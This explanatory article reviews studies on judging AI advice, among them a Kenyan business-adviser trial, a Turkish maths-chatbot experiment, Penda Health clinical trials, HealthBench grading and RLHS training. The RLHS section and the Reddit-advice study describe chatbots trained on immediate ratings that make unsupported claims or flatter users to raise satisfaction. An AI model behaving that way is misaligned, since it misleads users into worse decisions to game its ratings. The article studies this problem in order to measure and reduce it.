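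Some of the Character.AI researchers have since studied whether AI displaces time with other people. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group spent more time socialising and became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, and the difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they resumed using AI. Some said they had asked other people for help with tasks they would normally give to an assistant. Participants knew how long they had given up AI for, which may have influenced their answers. Most used AI mainly for work, so the effect could be quite different for people who talk to Character.AI for company.

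## AI business advice in Kenya and AI maths tutoring in Turkey

Most of the later results in the studies so far came from asking people how they felt. Two experiments from 2023 used sales, profits and exam results, which don't depend on anyone's opinion of the AI. In Kenya, an AI adviser had no clear effect on small businesses' average sales and profits, but it seems to have reduced those of the weaker businesses by nearly 10%. In Turkey, school students who practised maths with a chatbot solved more practice problems than their classmates, but did worse in an exam taken without the chatbot. Both experiments used GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced, so they are more useful as examples of measurement than as evidence about current assistants.

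### An adviser on WhatsApp

For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs through Facebook advertisements that didn't mention AI. The typical participant was 26, had a college degree and had been running a business for a year. Their businesses included poultry farms, fast-food stalls and internet cafés.

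The researchers randomly chose 322 of the business owners to get free use of a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp. It answered each question with three to five practical suggestions, and owners could type a number to learn more about one of them. Its instructions steered it towards cheap options that suited Kenya, such as borrowing from family instead of looking for venture capital.

The other 318 received links to business guides from the International Labour Organization. Earlier research had found that people rarely use such guides, and only one participant mentioned them when describing changes to their business. The guides served as a placebo. Because both groups received some help, the AI group had less reason to report better figures to please the researchers.

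Owners answered three surveys before the assistant was introduced, and 97% completed all four surveys in the two months afterwards. Each survey asked about sales and profits over the past 7 days and the past 30. The online appendix by Otis and colleagues gives the wording, for example "How much money did you collect from all of your customers in KSH?" (Kenyan shillings). Owners with no business still open entered zero, so failed businesses stayed in the data.

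These are still self-reports, and some owners probably guessed. But the questions were about takings, not whether the advice had helped, so owners could answer accurately without having any opinion of the assistant.

Profits vary so much between small businesses that a single survey would have given only an imprecise estimate of the assistant's effect. After the assistant's launch, the control group's monthly profit averaged 25,699 shillings, or roughly $160, with a standard deviation of 27,924. With about 320 owners in each group, comparing one month's profits would have left a margin of error of about 4,800 shillings, almost a fifth of the average. The researchers therefore combined weekly and monthly sales and profits into one index, capped extreme values, pooled the four later surveys and adjusted for each owner's earlier results.

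### Opposite effects behind an average near zero

The table shows the 2024 working paper's estimates of the assistant's effect on this index, in standard deviations. The researchers split owners at the median of their performance before the experiment.

| Businesses | Effect of the assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 |
| Weaker half | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Stronger half | +0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 |

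The average of −0.09 and +0.19 is 0.05, so someone who saw only the first row would conclude that the assistant had very little effect.

The fact that weak businesses often recover and strong ones often slip back can't explain the split, because the researchers compared weaker businesses with other weaker businesses and stronger ones with other stronger ones. They had also registered the comparison in advance, which matters because anyone who divides a sample in enough ways will eventually find a difference. They had also planned to compare owners by gender and by previous use of ChatGPT, and found no clear split in either.

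The version published in Management Science, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the weaker businesses lost nearly 10% and that the stronger ones "may have benefited by over 15%". The "may" is justified, because the interval around the estimate for the stronger half includes zero, and the evidence for the gain is weaker than the evidence for the loss. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, which the same researchers wrote for a wider audience in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, presents the 15% gain as fact.

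The split was also visible in the spread of profits. Before the experiment, the standard deviation of monthly profits was about the same in both groups. Afterwards it was 22% larger in the AI group, although average profits differed by only about 1%. A few very successful businesses could have caused that increase by themselves, so a wider spread is only a warning sign, but a company could easily check for it.

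The average effect can be positive even when half the users are worse off. Suppose a weak business makes 10,000 shillings a month and loses 10% of that, while a strong one makes 40,000 and gains 15%. The average gain is 2,500 shillings, but the weak business has lost 1,000 and its owner was less able to afford a loss.

### Why the weaker businesses may have lost money

Otis and colleagues first checked whether weaker owners had asked different questions. In the working paper, 88% of the weaker owners and 84% of the stronger ones had asked the assistant at least one question, and they asked about similar subjects. The researchers trained a statistical model to predict from an owner's messages whether the business was weak or strong, and it was right 49% of the time, no better than chance. It did no better with the assistant's replies. Otis and colleagues had suggested in a February 2024 draft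 that weaker owners asked about harder problems, but later abandoned that explanation.

The researchers now think the difference came from which suggestions owners carried out. The average owner received about two dozen suggestions, some generic and some specific. Among the stronger owners, one began renting out gaming accessories in an internet café, and another found a way to keep the power on during blackouts. Weaker owners were more likely to choose discounts and advertising. About 53% of weaker owners with the assistant mentioned one or the other when describing changes to their business, compared with 41% of those without it.

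Discounts can be expensive for a business with thin margins. A hypothetical shop that buys milk at 50 shillings a litre and sells it at 60 makes 10 shillings a litre. A 10% discount cuts that to 4 shillings, so the shop must sell two and a half times as much milk to earn the same profit.

Two conversations in the appendix show how differently owners could treat the advice. A fast-food seller from the stronger half, with a stall next to a minibus stop, objected that unusual dishes would cost more and might scare off low-income customers. The seller tried one special meal, found the returns "quite fair", and asked for advice before changing the whole menu. When the assistant recommended customer feedback, the seller pointed out that many customers were just passing through. A milk seller from the weaker half took up a suggestion to sell other dairy products and struggled to find a reliable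 supplier. When the seller later reported that yoghurt hadn't worked, the assistant suggested making cheese.

This explanation is less certain than the split itself, because the researchers developed it after seeing the results. Their own figures also complicate it, since 55% of stronger owners without the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising, slightly more than among the weaker owners who had it. Discounts and advertising therefore can't be bad for every business. Stronger owners may have known when to use them, as the researchers believe, or may just have had enough cash to survive a failed promotion, and the experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

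It is also hard to say whether the advice was sound. "Lower your prices" is one reasonable suggestion for a typical shop, and the assistant knew only what the owner had typed. An expert grading the transcripts would probably have given both halves similar marks, because the replies were similar. But a stricter expert might have objected that the assistant should have asked about profit margins before mentioning discounts.

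### What ratings and usage would have shown

In the surveys, owners rated the quality and relevance of the business advice they had received from all sources in the past 30 days. Access to the assistant made no consistent difference to these ratings in either half. The ratings didn't measure the assistant directly, but they showed no sign that it was harming the weaker businesses.

Usage figures would have been no more helpful. Weaker owners sent the assistant an average of 18.7 messages (median 9), and stronger owners sent 15.5 (median 8). A company that judged the product by engagement would have concluded that it served the weaker businesses at least as well. Otis and colleagues also asked about 16 good management habits, such as checking competitors' prices and keeping a written budget, and found no clear change in those either.

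A company would have needed sales figures from before and after, a control group, and a reason to look at weaker businesses separately to discover the harm. In their magazine article, the researchers advise organisations to check whether an AI tool leads to better decisions for some users than for others. They also suggest giving the tool more information about each business so it can filter out generic advice. David Holtz, one of the researchers, says in Columbia Business School's *AI widening gap between high and low performers* that there is some evidence that human coaches can help people use AI advice well.

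### Practising maths with and without a chatbot

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested how students in Turkey manage without AI after practising with it. The study appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2025. It included 839 high-school students, according to *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a survey of such experiments.

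The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to three conditions. According to Knowledge at Wharton, some students practised with GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Others had GPT Tutor, which included input from teachers and was designed to give hints instead of answers. The rest had only traditional resources such as their textbooks. Everyone then took an exam without AI.

The table combines percentages from KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* with the 2026 survey's estimates in standard deviations (SD). All figures are relative to students who had no AI.

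| | Practice problems solved | Exam score | Exam effect in SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower | −0.19 |
| Tutor version | 127% more | No clear difference | −0.01 |

Both chatbots greatly improved students' practice scores. On the exam, students who had used the plain chatbot did worse than they would have without it. Those who had used the tutor version did about as well as they would have without it, despite having solved more practice problems.

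Students who had used the plain chatbot didn't realise they had learned less, and those who had used the tutor version thought they had done better in the exam than they had. Asking students how much they had learned would therefore have missed the harm from the plain chatbot and suggested a benefit from the tutor version that didn't exist.

Bastani and colleagues think students used the plain chatbot as a crutch, letting it do work they needed to practise themselves. Many of these conversations would have passed OpenAI's August 2025 test of whether people leave having done what they came for, because students who came for an answer got one.

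Bastani and colleagues point out that people still need skills of their own where AI makes mistakes and somebody has to check its work. A student who can't solve a problem alone will have trouble noticing that the chatbot got it wrong. The exam could still be called unfair because people will usually have AI available outside school, but that is a good argument only about skills nobody needs any more.

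The exam took place in the same session as the practice, so it was not really a long-term outcome, but it was informative because the researchers had taken the AI away. When advice is meant to teach people, a company may be able to learn a lot within an hour by testing what they can do unaided, though it would need another exam months later to see whether the difference lasts.

### Newer trials of tutoring and business advice

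More recent trials of AI tutors have had better results. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), the LearnLM team at Google and the education company Eedi had expert tutors supervise an AI model as it taught maths to students in five UK secondary schools. The tutors approved 76.4% of its messages with at most a character or two changed. The 165 students in the trial did at least as well with the supervised AI as with human tutors on every learning outcome. Because a tutor could rewrite any message, the trial can't show how students would have done with the AI alone.

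*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) tested an AI platform called Medly with students preparing for GCSE science, the exams that pupils in England usually take at 16. Students assigned to Medly scored an average of 13.95 marks on a later test, compared with 11.39 for those who revised as usual, a gain of 0.33 standard deviations. Only 644 of the 929 students who took the first test also took the second, and the dropout rate was higher in the control group (33.2%) than in the Medly group (27.7%). The gain would disappear if the missing control students would have outscored the missing Medly students by roughly six marks, which is unlikely. Smaller differences between the missing students could still have made the gain look larger or smaller than it was.

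*StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors, human tutors and no tutoring for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, and found equivalent gains from AI and human tutoring. The researchers set a quarter of a standard deviation as the smallest difference that would matter, then tested whether the true difference was smaller than that. They did this because a study that merely fails to find a difference may have been too small to detect one.

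These AI tutors used newer models than the Turkish maths experiment and were built for teaching, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the models rather than the design. A stronger model also doesn't guarantee good results in schools. FutureEd describes a 2025 experiment in Turkey with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students, led by Alp Sungu, who also worked on the maths experiment. The draft paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, has not been peer reviewed. Sungu thinks teachers may be letting AI write their lesson plans and homework with very little input.

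There is less new evidence on business advice. Buteau's *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work* summarises a March 2026 working paper by Kim, Kim and Koning. Koning also worked on the Kenyan study. The paper's field experiment with 515 startups suggests that access to AI tools is not enough, and that firms gain when they learn where to reorganise their work around AI. This fits the Kenyan finding that access alone didn't raise average profits.

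AI can instead reduce inequality when the task is well defined. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*, found that AI reduced the performance gap between people with more and less education while they were using it, but a gap remained in a follow-up exercise without AI. Someone with weak writing skills can send an AI-written email almost unchanged, whereas a struggling shopkeeper given five suggestions still has to choose among them. A current model that asked more about the business first might spare the shopkeeper some of that work, but testing this would require another experiment that measures sales.

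### When a later outcome gets recorded anyway

The researchers in Kenya and Turkey could measure results without anyone having to remember the advice or decide whether it had helped, because each outcome had an obvious number. Shopkeepers need to know roughly how much money came in, and schools routinely mark exams.

Fixed timing made the results comparable. All the students took an exam after their practice, and every business owner reported on the 7 and 30 days before a survey. If owners had chosen when to report, many might have waited for a good month. The effects also came quickly, since a price cut changes takings the same week.

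Between the earlier and later surveys in Kenya, average monthly profits rose by about 37% in the AI group and by about 28% in the control group. Without a randomly assigned control group, a company could have advertised the whole 37% as the result of its assistant.

Personal advice often lacks at least one of these conditions, as the table shows.

| Decision | Number that may already exist | When to check it | What the number leaves out |
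|---|---|---|---|
| How to pay off a credit card | Balance on the card | Every month | Other debts, and what the person went without |
| How to lower blood pressure | Readings at home or at a clinic | After some weeks | Side effects and effort |
| Whether to leave a job | Salary | No natural date | Whether the new work is better |
| Whether to invest in a friend's restaurant | Savings | Perhaps 18 months later | The friendship |
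| Whether to leave a partner | None that settles it | No natural date | Almost everything that matters |

Debt advice most closely resembles the Kenyan case. A company that tests its advice by tracking card balances should look separately at people who began with large debts and those who began with small ones, in case the advice helps one group and hurts the other.

Career advice is harder to judge, because a higher salary isn't always a better result. The product manager at Monzo who wanted more meaningful work might happily take a pay cut, and a company that measured its advice by salary would count that as a failure.

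Even reliable records may not show whether relationship advice was good. Courts record divorces, but a divorce can leave someone much better or much worse off. A company that counted every divorce as a failure would train its assistant to keep people in bad marriages. Without divorce records, it would have to rely on users' own accounts, which depend partly on what the assistant told them about their partners.

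## AI advice to clinicians in Nairobi: fewer errors, unclear effects on patients

When no later record shows whether advice was good, experts can judge the advice itself. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) did this in Nairobi and also followed up with patients. It found that clinicians made fewer errors when an AI tool warned them of likely mistakes. Patients of clinicians who used the tool were slightly more likely to say they felt better, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

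### A second opinion during the visit

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer with three years of training and a year's internship. Its tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o whenever they finish a part of the record, such as the diagnosis. The officer then sees a green tick for no concern, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, or a red pop-up that they must acknowledge before continuing. The officer can overrule any warning.

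From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits to 106 clinicians. In the first month, clinicians with the tool often ignored red alerts, so Penda coached them and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The main results come from the seven weeks after that.

OpenAI paid for the study, chose the physicians who graded the visits, and helped analyse and report the results. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI and ten at Penda, so nearly all of them had an interest in the tool's success.

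### How physicians graded the visits

A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, graded a random sample of 5,666 visits. They read the notes, test results, diagnosis and treatment plan, but didn't know the study was about an AI tool. They scored four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a 1 or 2 as a meaningful error. The error rates in the table follow from the reductions Korom and colleagues published.

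| Part of the visit | Errors without the tool | Errors with the tool | Relative fall (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22 to 41) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1 to 19) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7 to 18) |

These are process measures, because the physicians judged the care from the clinicians' notes without waiting to see what happened to the patient. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end of the study. If a clinician asks about a fever but doesn't write down the answer, the notes look the same as if they had never asked, so some of the fall in history-taking errors may reflect better record-keeping. Better record-keeping less easily explains a fall in wrong prescriptions.

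### What patients reported

Penda phones patients eight days after a visit to ask whether they feel better, and the study used their answers as an outcome measure. The calls reached about 39% of patients. Of the patients reached, 3.8% of those treated with the tool said they felt the same or worse, compared with 4.3% of those treated without it. If the tool had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 23% of the time.

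The physicians found a treatment error in about half of the visits, yet some 96% of the patients who answered a phone call after eight days felt better by then. Many common illnesses go away regardless of what the clinician prescribes, so some errors may have been harmless. Others, such as a missed case of high blood pressure, could take years to do damage, so the follow-up was too short to show which errors were harmful.

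Penda also asked patients whether they had sought care elsewhere, but their answers were a misleading measure of recovery. Of those whose medicines the physicians considered inappropriate, 7.9% had done so, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate medicines. Korom and colleagues, who hadn't planned this analysis in advance, suggest that patients were content if they got the medicine they felt they needed. Even follow-up data can mostly reflect satisfaction, and a clinic that treated not seeking care elsewhere as a sign of recovery would reward unnecessary prescriptions.

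### How many patients the study needed

Suppose that the tool really does reduce the share of patients who don't feel better from 4.3% to 3.8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level, researchers need n patients in each group, where

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the significance level and the 80% chance, and p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. This gives

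n = 7.84 × (0.0412 + 0.0366) / 0.005² ≈ 24,400

Because the formula squares the gap, detecting an effect half as large would take about four times as many patients. Penda reached only 39% of patients by phone, so it would need about 63,000 visits in each group, or roughly eight months at the study's pace. This estimate is optimistic because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so they provide less information than unrelated patients would. A common correction is to multiply the sample by about 1.5, which would extend the study to a year.

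Penda reached 15,249 patients in all, but the published margins of error suggest that the comparison used about 9,000 of them, from the seven main weeks. Even with all 15,249, the study would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a real fall of this size, so the result is weak evidence that the tool doesn't help patients. A fall of half a percentage point would matter to Penda, which has 400,000 visits a year, because 2,000 more people would feel better each year.

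By the same formula, detecting the fall in treatment errors would take only about 750 visits in each group, because errors are common and the fall was large. An effect on recovery is harder to detect because few patients fail to recover and the clinician's decisions are only one influence on recovery. This is a strong practical reason to use process measures such as error rates.

### A later trial with better follow-up

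*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial designed to measure patients' outcomes. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled about 9,700 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for building the tool but had no role in the trial. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

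Research assistants phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit and lost touch with about 1%. The main outcome was treatment failure, which meant returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Six Kenyan family physicians decided which cases counted as treatment failures, without knowing which group each patient was in.

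Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. But after the researchers adjusted for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a 95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The direction probably changed because the two groups were split unevenly across clinics, which distorts the raw totals if some clinics see sicker patients. For example, the Pipeline clinic contributed 585 control patients and 90 AI patients, while Kawangware contributed 24 and 329.

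The estimate ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. Detecting a fall to 1.5% would have required about 16,000 patients in each group, after adjusting for patients who share a clinician. The researchers cite an estimate that detecting modest changes in deaths and hospital admissions would require more than 100,000 patients. Epocrates, a medical reference service, suggests that future trials may have to use process measures or combine several outcomes.

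Process measures were again better with the tool. In 2,000 visits that the panel reviewed, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher and those of an appropriate treatment plan 71% higher. Patients were equally satisfied in both groups. Narrower measures, such as whether feverish patients got the right antibiotics or adults with high blood pressure got a diagnosis, showed no clear improvement, though some of these involved few patients. Clinicians could also copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so the panel may have been partly rating text that GPT-4o wrote.

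Better advice can also fail to help because people don't act on it. The panel judged the tool's output safe and appropriate in 92% of 1,000 red alerts. Clinicians followed the advice fully in about 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. Unlike in the earlier study, they had no extra incentives to use the tool.

The trial's 14-day follow-up may also have been too short to capture some benefits. In an NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2026), a clinical officer called Njeri credits the tool with helping her catch an infant's heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. "That child would have just gone home," she says. This is one clinician's account of a visit after the trial. But if a child like this had gone home during the trial and stayed well for 14 days, the trial would have recorded no failure.

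### Outcome bias and benefits that nobody sees

Knowing the result of a decision distorts people's judgement of it, which is a problem when they judge advice by what happened next. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated this in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), using five studies that described decisions about medical treatment or monetary gambles, along with the results. Participants had all the information that the decision-maker had, yet they rated the same reasoning as worse if the result was bad. In the gambles, they also rated it as worse if the rejected option turned out well. The results influenced participants even though they said that results shouldn't affect such ratings.

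The finding about rejected options suggests that someone who heeds a warning not to invest in a friend's restaurant, then sees it thrive, will rate the warning too low even if it was sound. Experts who know the result can make the same mistake. Penda's 108 physicians avoided this problem because their forms ended with the treatment plan and didn't show what happened to the patient.

Expert judgement of this kind may be the only measure a company can realistically use for benefits that never become visible. Users can't report a harm they avoided, and a randomised trial can reveal it only if the groups are large enough and the researchers know which harm to look for. Penda could ask every patient the same question, but it would still have needed 24,400 answers in each group. No single question would suit everyone who asks an assistant about a mortgage, a sister or a change of career.

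Experts can read all of those conversations and judge whether the advice was sound. Companies can rely on these judgements only if experts are good at recognising sound advice.

### How HealthBench turns expert judgement into scores

OpenAI's HealthBench, a test of how AI models answer health questions, applies expert judgement on a large scale. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians and used 5,000 realistic conversations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Some conversations were synthetic, and others came from people trying to expose the models' weaknesses. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a paper on a Chinese counterpart, reports that HealthBench has 48,562 scoring criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation.

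Each criterion describes something a reply should or shouldn't contain and is worth between −10 and +10 points. A grading model, GPT-4.1, decides whether the reply meets each one. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible. Here is an invented example for a 60-year-old man with pain spreading from his chest to his left arm.

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
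| Tells him to get emergency help now | +10 | Met | Not met |
| Explains that this could be a heart attack | +6 | Met | Met |
| Asks about breathlessness or sweating | +4 | Not met | Met |
| Says he can wait until morning | −10 | Not met | Not met |
| Score | | 16/20 = 80% | 10/20 = 50% |

Reply B earns half marks even though it doesn't advise him to go to hospital, because points for good explanations can make up for a dangerous omission. A company that cares about such omissions should report them separately.

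OpenAI checked the grading model against 60,896 grades from physicians and got 0.709 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI health summaries, repeated the check on a sample and got 0.707. No grader could reach 1, because the physicians disagreed with one another.

OpenAI has since released more specialised tests, including *HealthBench Professional* (April 2026), which covers tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT. At least three physicians wrote and reviewed the criteria for each example. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, GPT-5.4 running in OpenAI's product for clinicians scored 59.0, while answers written by physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7. The article notes that OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it. The physicians'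 lower score could mean that the model gives better answers, or that the criteria reward thoroughness that practising doctors consider unnecessary.

The test closest to personal advice covers mental health conversations, and OpenAI designed it with licensed experts. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) says that earlier tests focused on emergencies, while people also ask about everyday stress and difficult relationships.

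### What the criteria miss

A list of criteria can only reward or penalise what its writers anticipated, so a model that invents a drug interaction no criterion mentions may keep the same score. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) examines this weakness in medical scoring by inserting false statements into answers and comparing the scores of the original and altered versions. Three strong grading models didn't always agree on which version was better.

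Physicians may also write criteria that are medically correct but measure quality badly, for example by counting the same point twice. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) reports that design flaws are pervasive in the criteria of three clinical tests. *GAPS* (2025) states that HealthBench gives no clear reason why one criterion is worth more than another. In the chest-pain example, changing the first criterion from 10 points to 5 would leave Reply A with 11 points out of 15 and Reply B with 10, so the dangerous reply would score almost as well.

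An average score also depends on which conversations the test includes. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) identified 332 conversations about mental health in HealthBench. About 27% concerned postpartum depression, 4.5% a suicidal crisis, and 0.9% (about three conversations) psychosis. A model could handle psychosis very badly with almost no effect on its overall score.

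Most basically, experts can recognise good advice only if somebody has found out what works. *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) used an AI model, with some manual checks, to compare the criteria of HealthBench Professional with medical guidelines. The guidelines supported 881 of the 985 clinical criteria, or 89%, and contradicted 28. This is reassuring because good guidelines draw on studies of what happened to patients, so a physician's grade partly reflects earlier outcome research.

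Physician review of AI answers is no substitute for checking what happens to the people who receive the advice, because reviewers can't see whether someone misunderstood an answer, ignored it, or left out an important symptom. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *260 врачей из 60 стран проверили 600 тысяч ответов ChatGPT Health* (2026) that physicians reviewed more than 600,000 answers during the development of OpenAI's health product, but that no data on patients' outcomes after using it have appeared.

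### How far experts agree

Penda's physicians often disagreed when they graded the same visit. Two physicians' scores were within one point of each other 66–78% of the time. Despite training and worked examples, their agreement on whether there was any error was only 0.22 to 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was similar among the experts who graded personal advice for the British trial.

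Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, examined why physicians grade replies differently. Physicians agreed about clearly good and clearly bad replies but split over borderline ones. The identity of the physician explained only 2.4% of the variation in grades, so a few unusually strict or lenient physicians weren't the cause. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference, while missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement. Clearer cases would help only a little, because these problems explained about 3% of the variation and most of it remained unexplained.

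Disagreement among physicians matters less when comparing two versions of an assistant than when judging one conversation. If physicians are randomly too harsh or too lenient, their errors mostly cancel out over thousands of visits, which is how Korom and colleagues could find a clear difference despite poor agreement. But hiring more experts doesn't remove a preference they all share.

AI graders may share biases too. When Korom and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the Penda visits, it agreed with physicians slightly more than they agreed with one another. But its grades showed a 21.5% fall in treatment errors, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' grades. It may have graded more consistently, or it may have favoured notes that another OpenAI model had helped to shape.

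### Whether experts prefer pleasing answers

Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Gives Advice*, compared AI advice with popular human advice on 50 posts from a Reddit forum about self-discipline. Through the survey site Prolific, they recruited 161 people who give advice at work, such as teachers, human resources staff, coaches and counsellors. Together, these raters judged the top-voted comment on each post, another highly rated comment, and replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5, without knowing the sources. The researchers call the raters experts but concede that they "may not technically be" experts.

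The raters preferred both models' replies over the Reddit comments. When the researchers asked them to imagine the person following the advice for several months and to rank the replies by long-term benefit, the models' lead grew. This is encouraging for AI advice, but the raters were only predicting the benefit and never found out what happened to anyone.

Raters thought GPT-4o's advice was slightly more aimed at pleasing the person than GPT-5's, yet they scored it slightly higher on everything else, including likely effectiveness. Its lead on long-term benefit was not statistically clear, and the two models were level in the overall ranking. This is some evidence that the raters didn't mark advice down for flattery. They may have been right not to, since a warm reply can also be more useful, but the study can't separate warmth from the models' other differences.

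Length may also have influenced the raters. For a follow-up with 49 new raters, an AI model revised the top Reddit comments in two ways. The versions it revised freely averaged 317 words and ranked first overall, while those revised according to the first raters' suggestions averaged 120 words and ranked last. Following the suggestions made the advice less sycophantic but not consistently more popular. The versions also differed in content, so this is only weak evidence that raters mistake thoroughness for quality.

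Penda's physicians, by contrast, gave lower marks for unnecessary medicines that patients seem to have wanted. They had a specific question to answer and could draw on decades of research into which patients benefit from which drugs. Kumar's raters had to judge whether advice about procrastination was "likely to be effective", with much less to guide them. Experts in relationships or careers are often in the same position, so a company that relies on their judgement should ask them about specific faults, such as taking one side of a quarrel without hearing the other, instead of asking which reply they prefer.

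## Training a chatbot on simulated consequences of its advice

Experts who judge advice about a career or a marriage have little research on what works. A company could instead have an AI model simulate what happens after someone follows the advice, and collect a rating only then. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried this with shopping advice and called the method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. People gave the resulting chatbot about the same immediate ratings as one trained in the ordinary way, but they made much better purchases with it. The method would help with advice about people's lives only if a model could predict consequences that nobody has recorded.

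### Foresight value and hindsight value

Someone who rates a conversation as soon as it ends has to guess how things will turn out. The chatbot has just influenced that guess, so training on such ratings can reward it for making people too optimistic. Liang and colleagues express the problem in two formulas, shown here in slightly simpler notation:

foresight value = Σ b(s | z) × EU(s, z)

hindsight value = Σ P(s | w) × EU(s, z)

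- s is a possible state of the world when the conversation ends, such as one in which a certain television has 8K resolution, and Σ means adding up over all such states.
- z is the user's state of mind after the conversation, including what they now believe.
- b(s | z) is the probability that the user gives to s.
- w is the information available to a world model, which is a model that predicts what happens next. It leaves out the conversation.
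- P(s | w) is the probability of s according to the world model.
- EU(s, z) is expected utility, or how well things will go for the user on average if the world is in state s and they act on z.

The formulas differ only in that the first uses the user's probabilities and the second uses the world model's. Because a reply can change the user's beliefs but not the world model's estimate, it matters in the second formula only by affecting what the user does next.

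As an invented example, suppose a shopper needs an 8K television, and the catalogue doesn't say whether the cheapest one has 8K. The true chance that it does is 30%. Buying it is worth 1 if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the chatbot claims the television has 8K, the shopper becomes 95% sure and buys it. The foresight value, calculated from the shopper's belief, is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. The hindsight value, calculated from the true chance, is 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40. If the chatbot admits that the catalogue doesn't say, the shopper buys nothing and both values are 0. Training on foresight value would therefore reward the unsupported claim, while training on hindsight value would reward the admission.

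### The training loop

The researchers simulated an online shop, a restaurant guide and a course adviser. Customers chose among three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see the features, though the list left some unspecified, and the customer had to ask about them. In the shop, training went like this:

1. The customer states a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and the chatbot gives advice.
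2. The customer decides which product to buy, if any.
3. The world model simulates the result, and the customer learns whether the product meets the requirement.
4. The customer compares the experience with a visit to another shop's chatbot and says which service was better.
5. The researchers update the chatbot to make replies like the preferred ones more likely.

Ordinary RLHF skips the third step. Llama 3.1 70B played the customer and served as the world model, so the training involved no real shoppers. The chatbots were two much smaller models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and the researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons for each kind of advice.

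To check the simulated customer, Liang and colleagues asked 30 people to judge each of ten pairs of shops. The simulated customer agreed with the majority on all ten. This is encouraging, but a simulator that agreed with people only 74% of the time would still get ten out of ten in about one of every 20 such checks. The check also tested predictions of which shop people prefer, which is easier to predict than what happens to them later.

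### Scoring a purchase

Liang and colleagues didn't rely on ratings to decide which chatbot was better. They calculated each customer's utility from the requirement and the prices.

| Customer's decision | Utility |
|---|---|
| Buys nothing | 0 |
| Buys a product that fails the requirement | −1 |
| Pays $1,000 for a suitable product when the cheapest suitable one costs $800 | 800 / 1,000 = 0.8 |
| Buys the cheapest suitable product | 1 |

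The next table shows the results for Llama 2 7B in the simulated shop. The researchers trained the model with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, and converted satisfaction ratings to a scale from −1 to 1.

| Training | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, with Llama 3.1 70B as the world model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, with the small chatbot's own model as the world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

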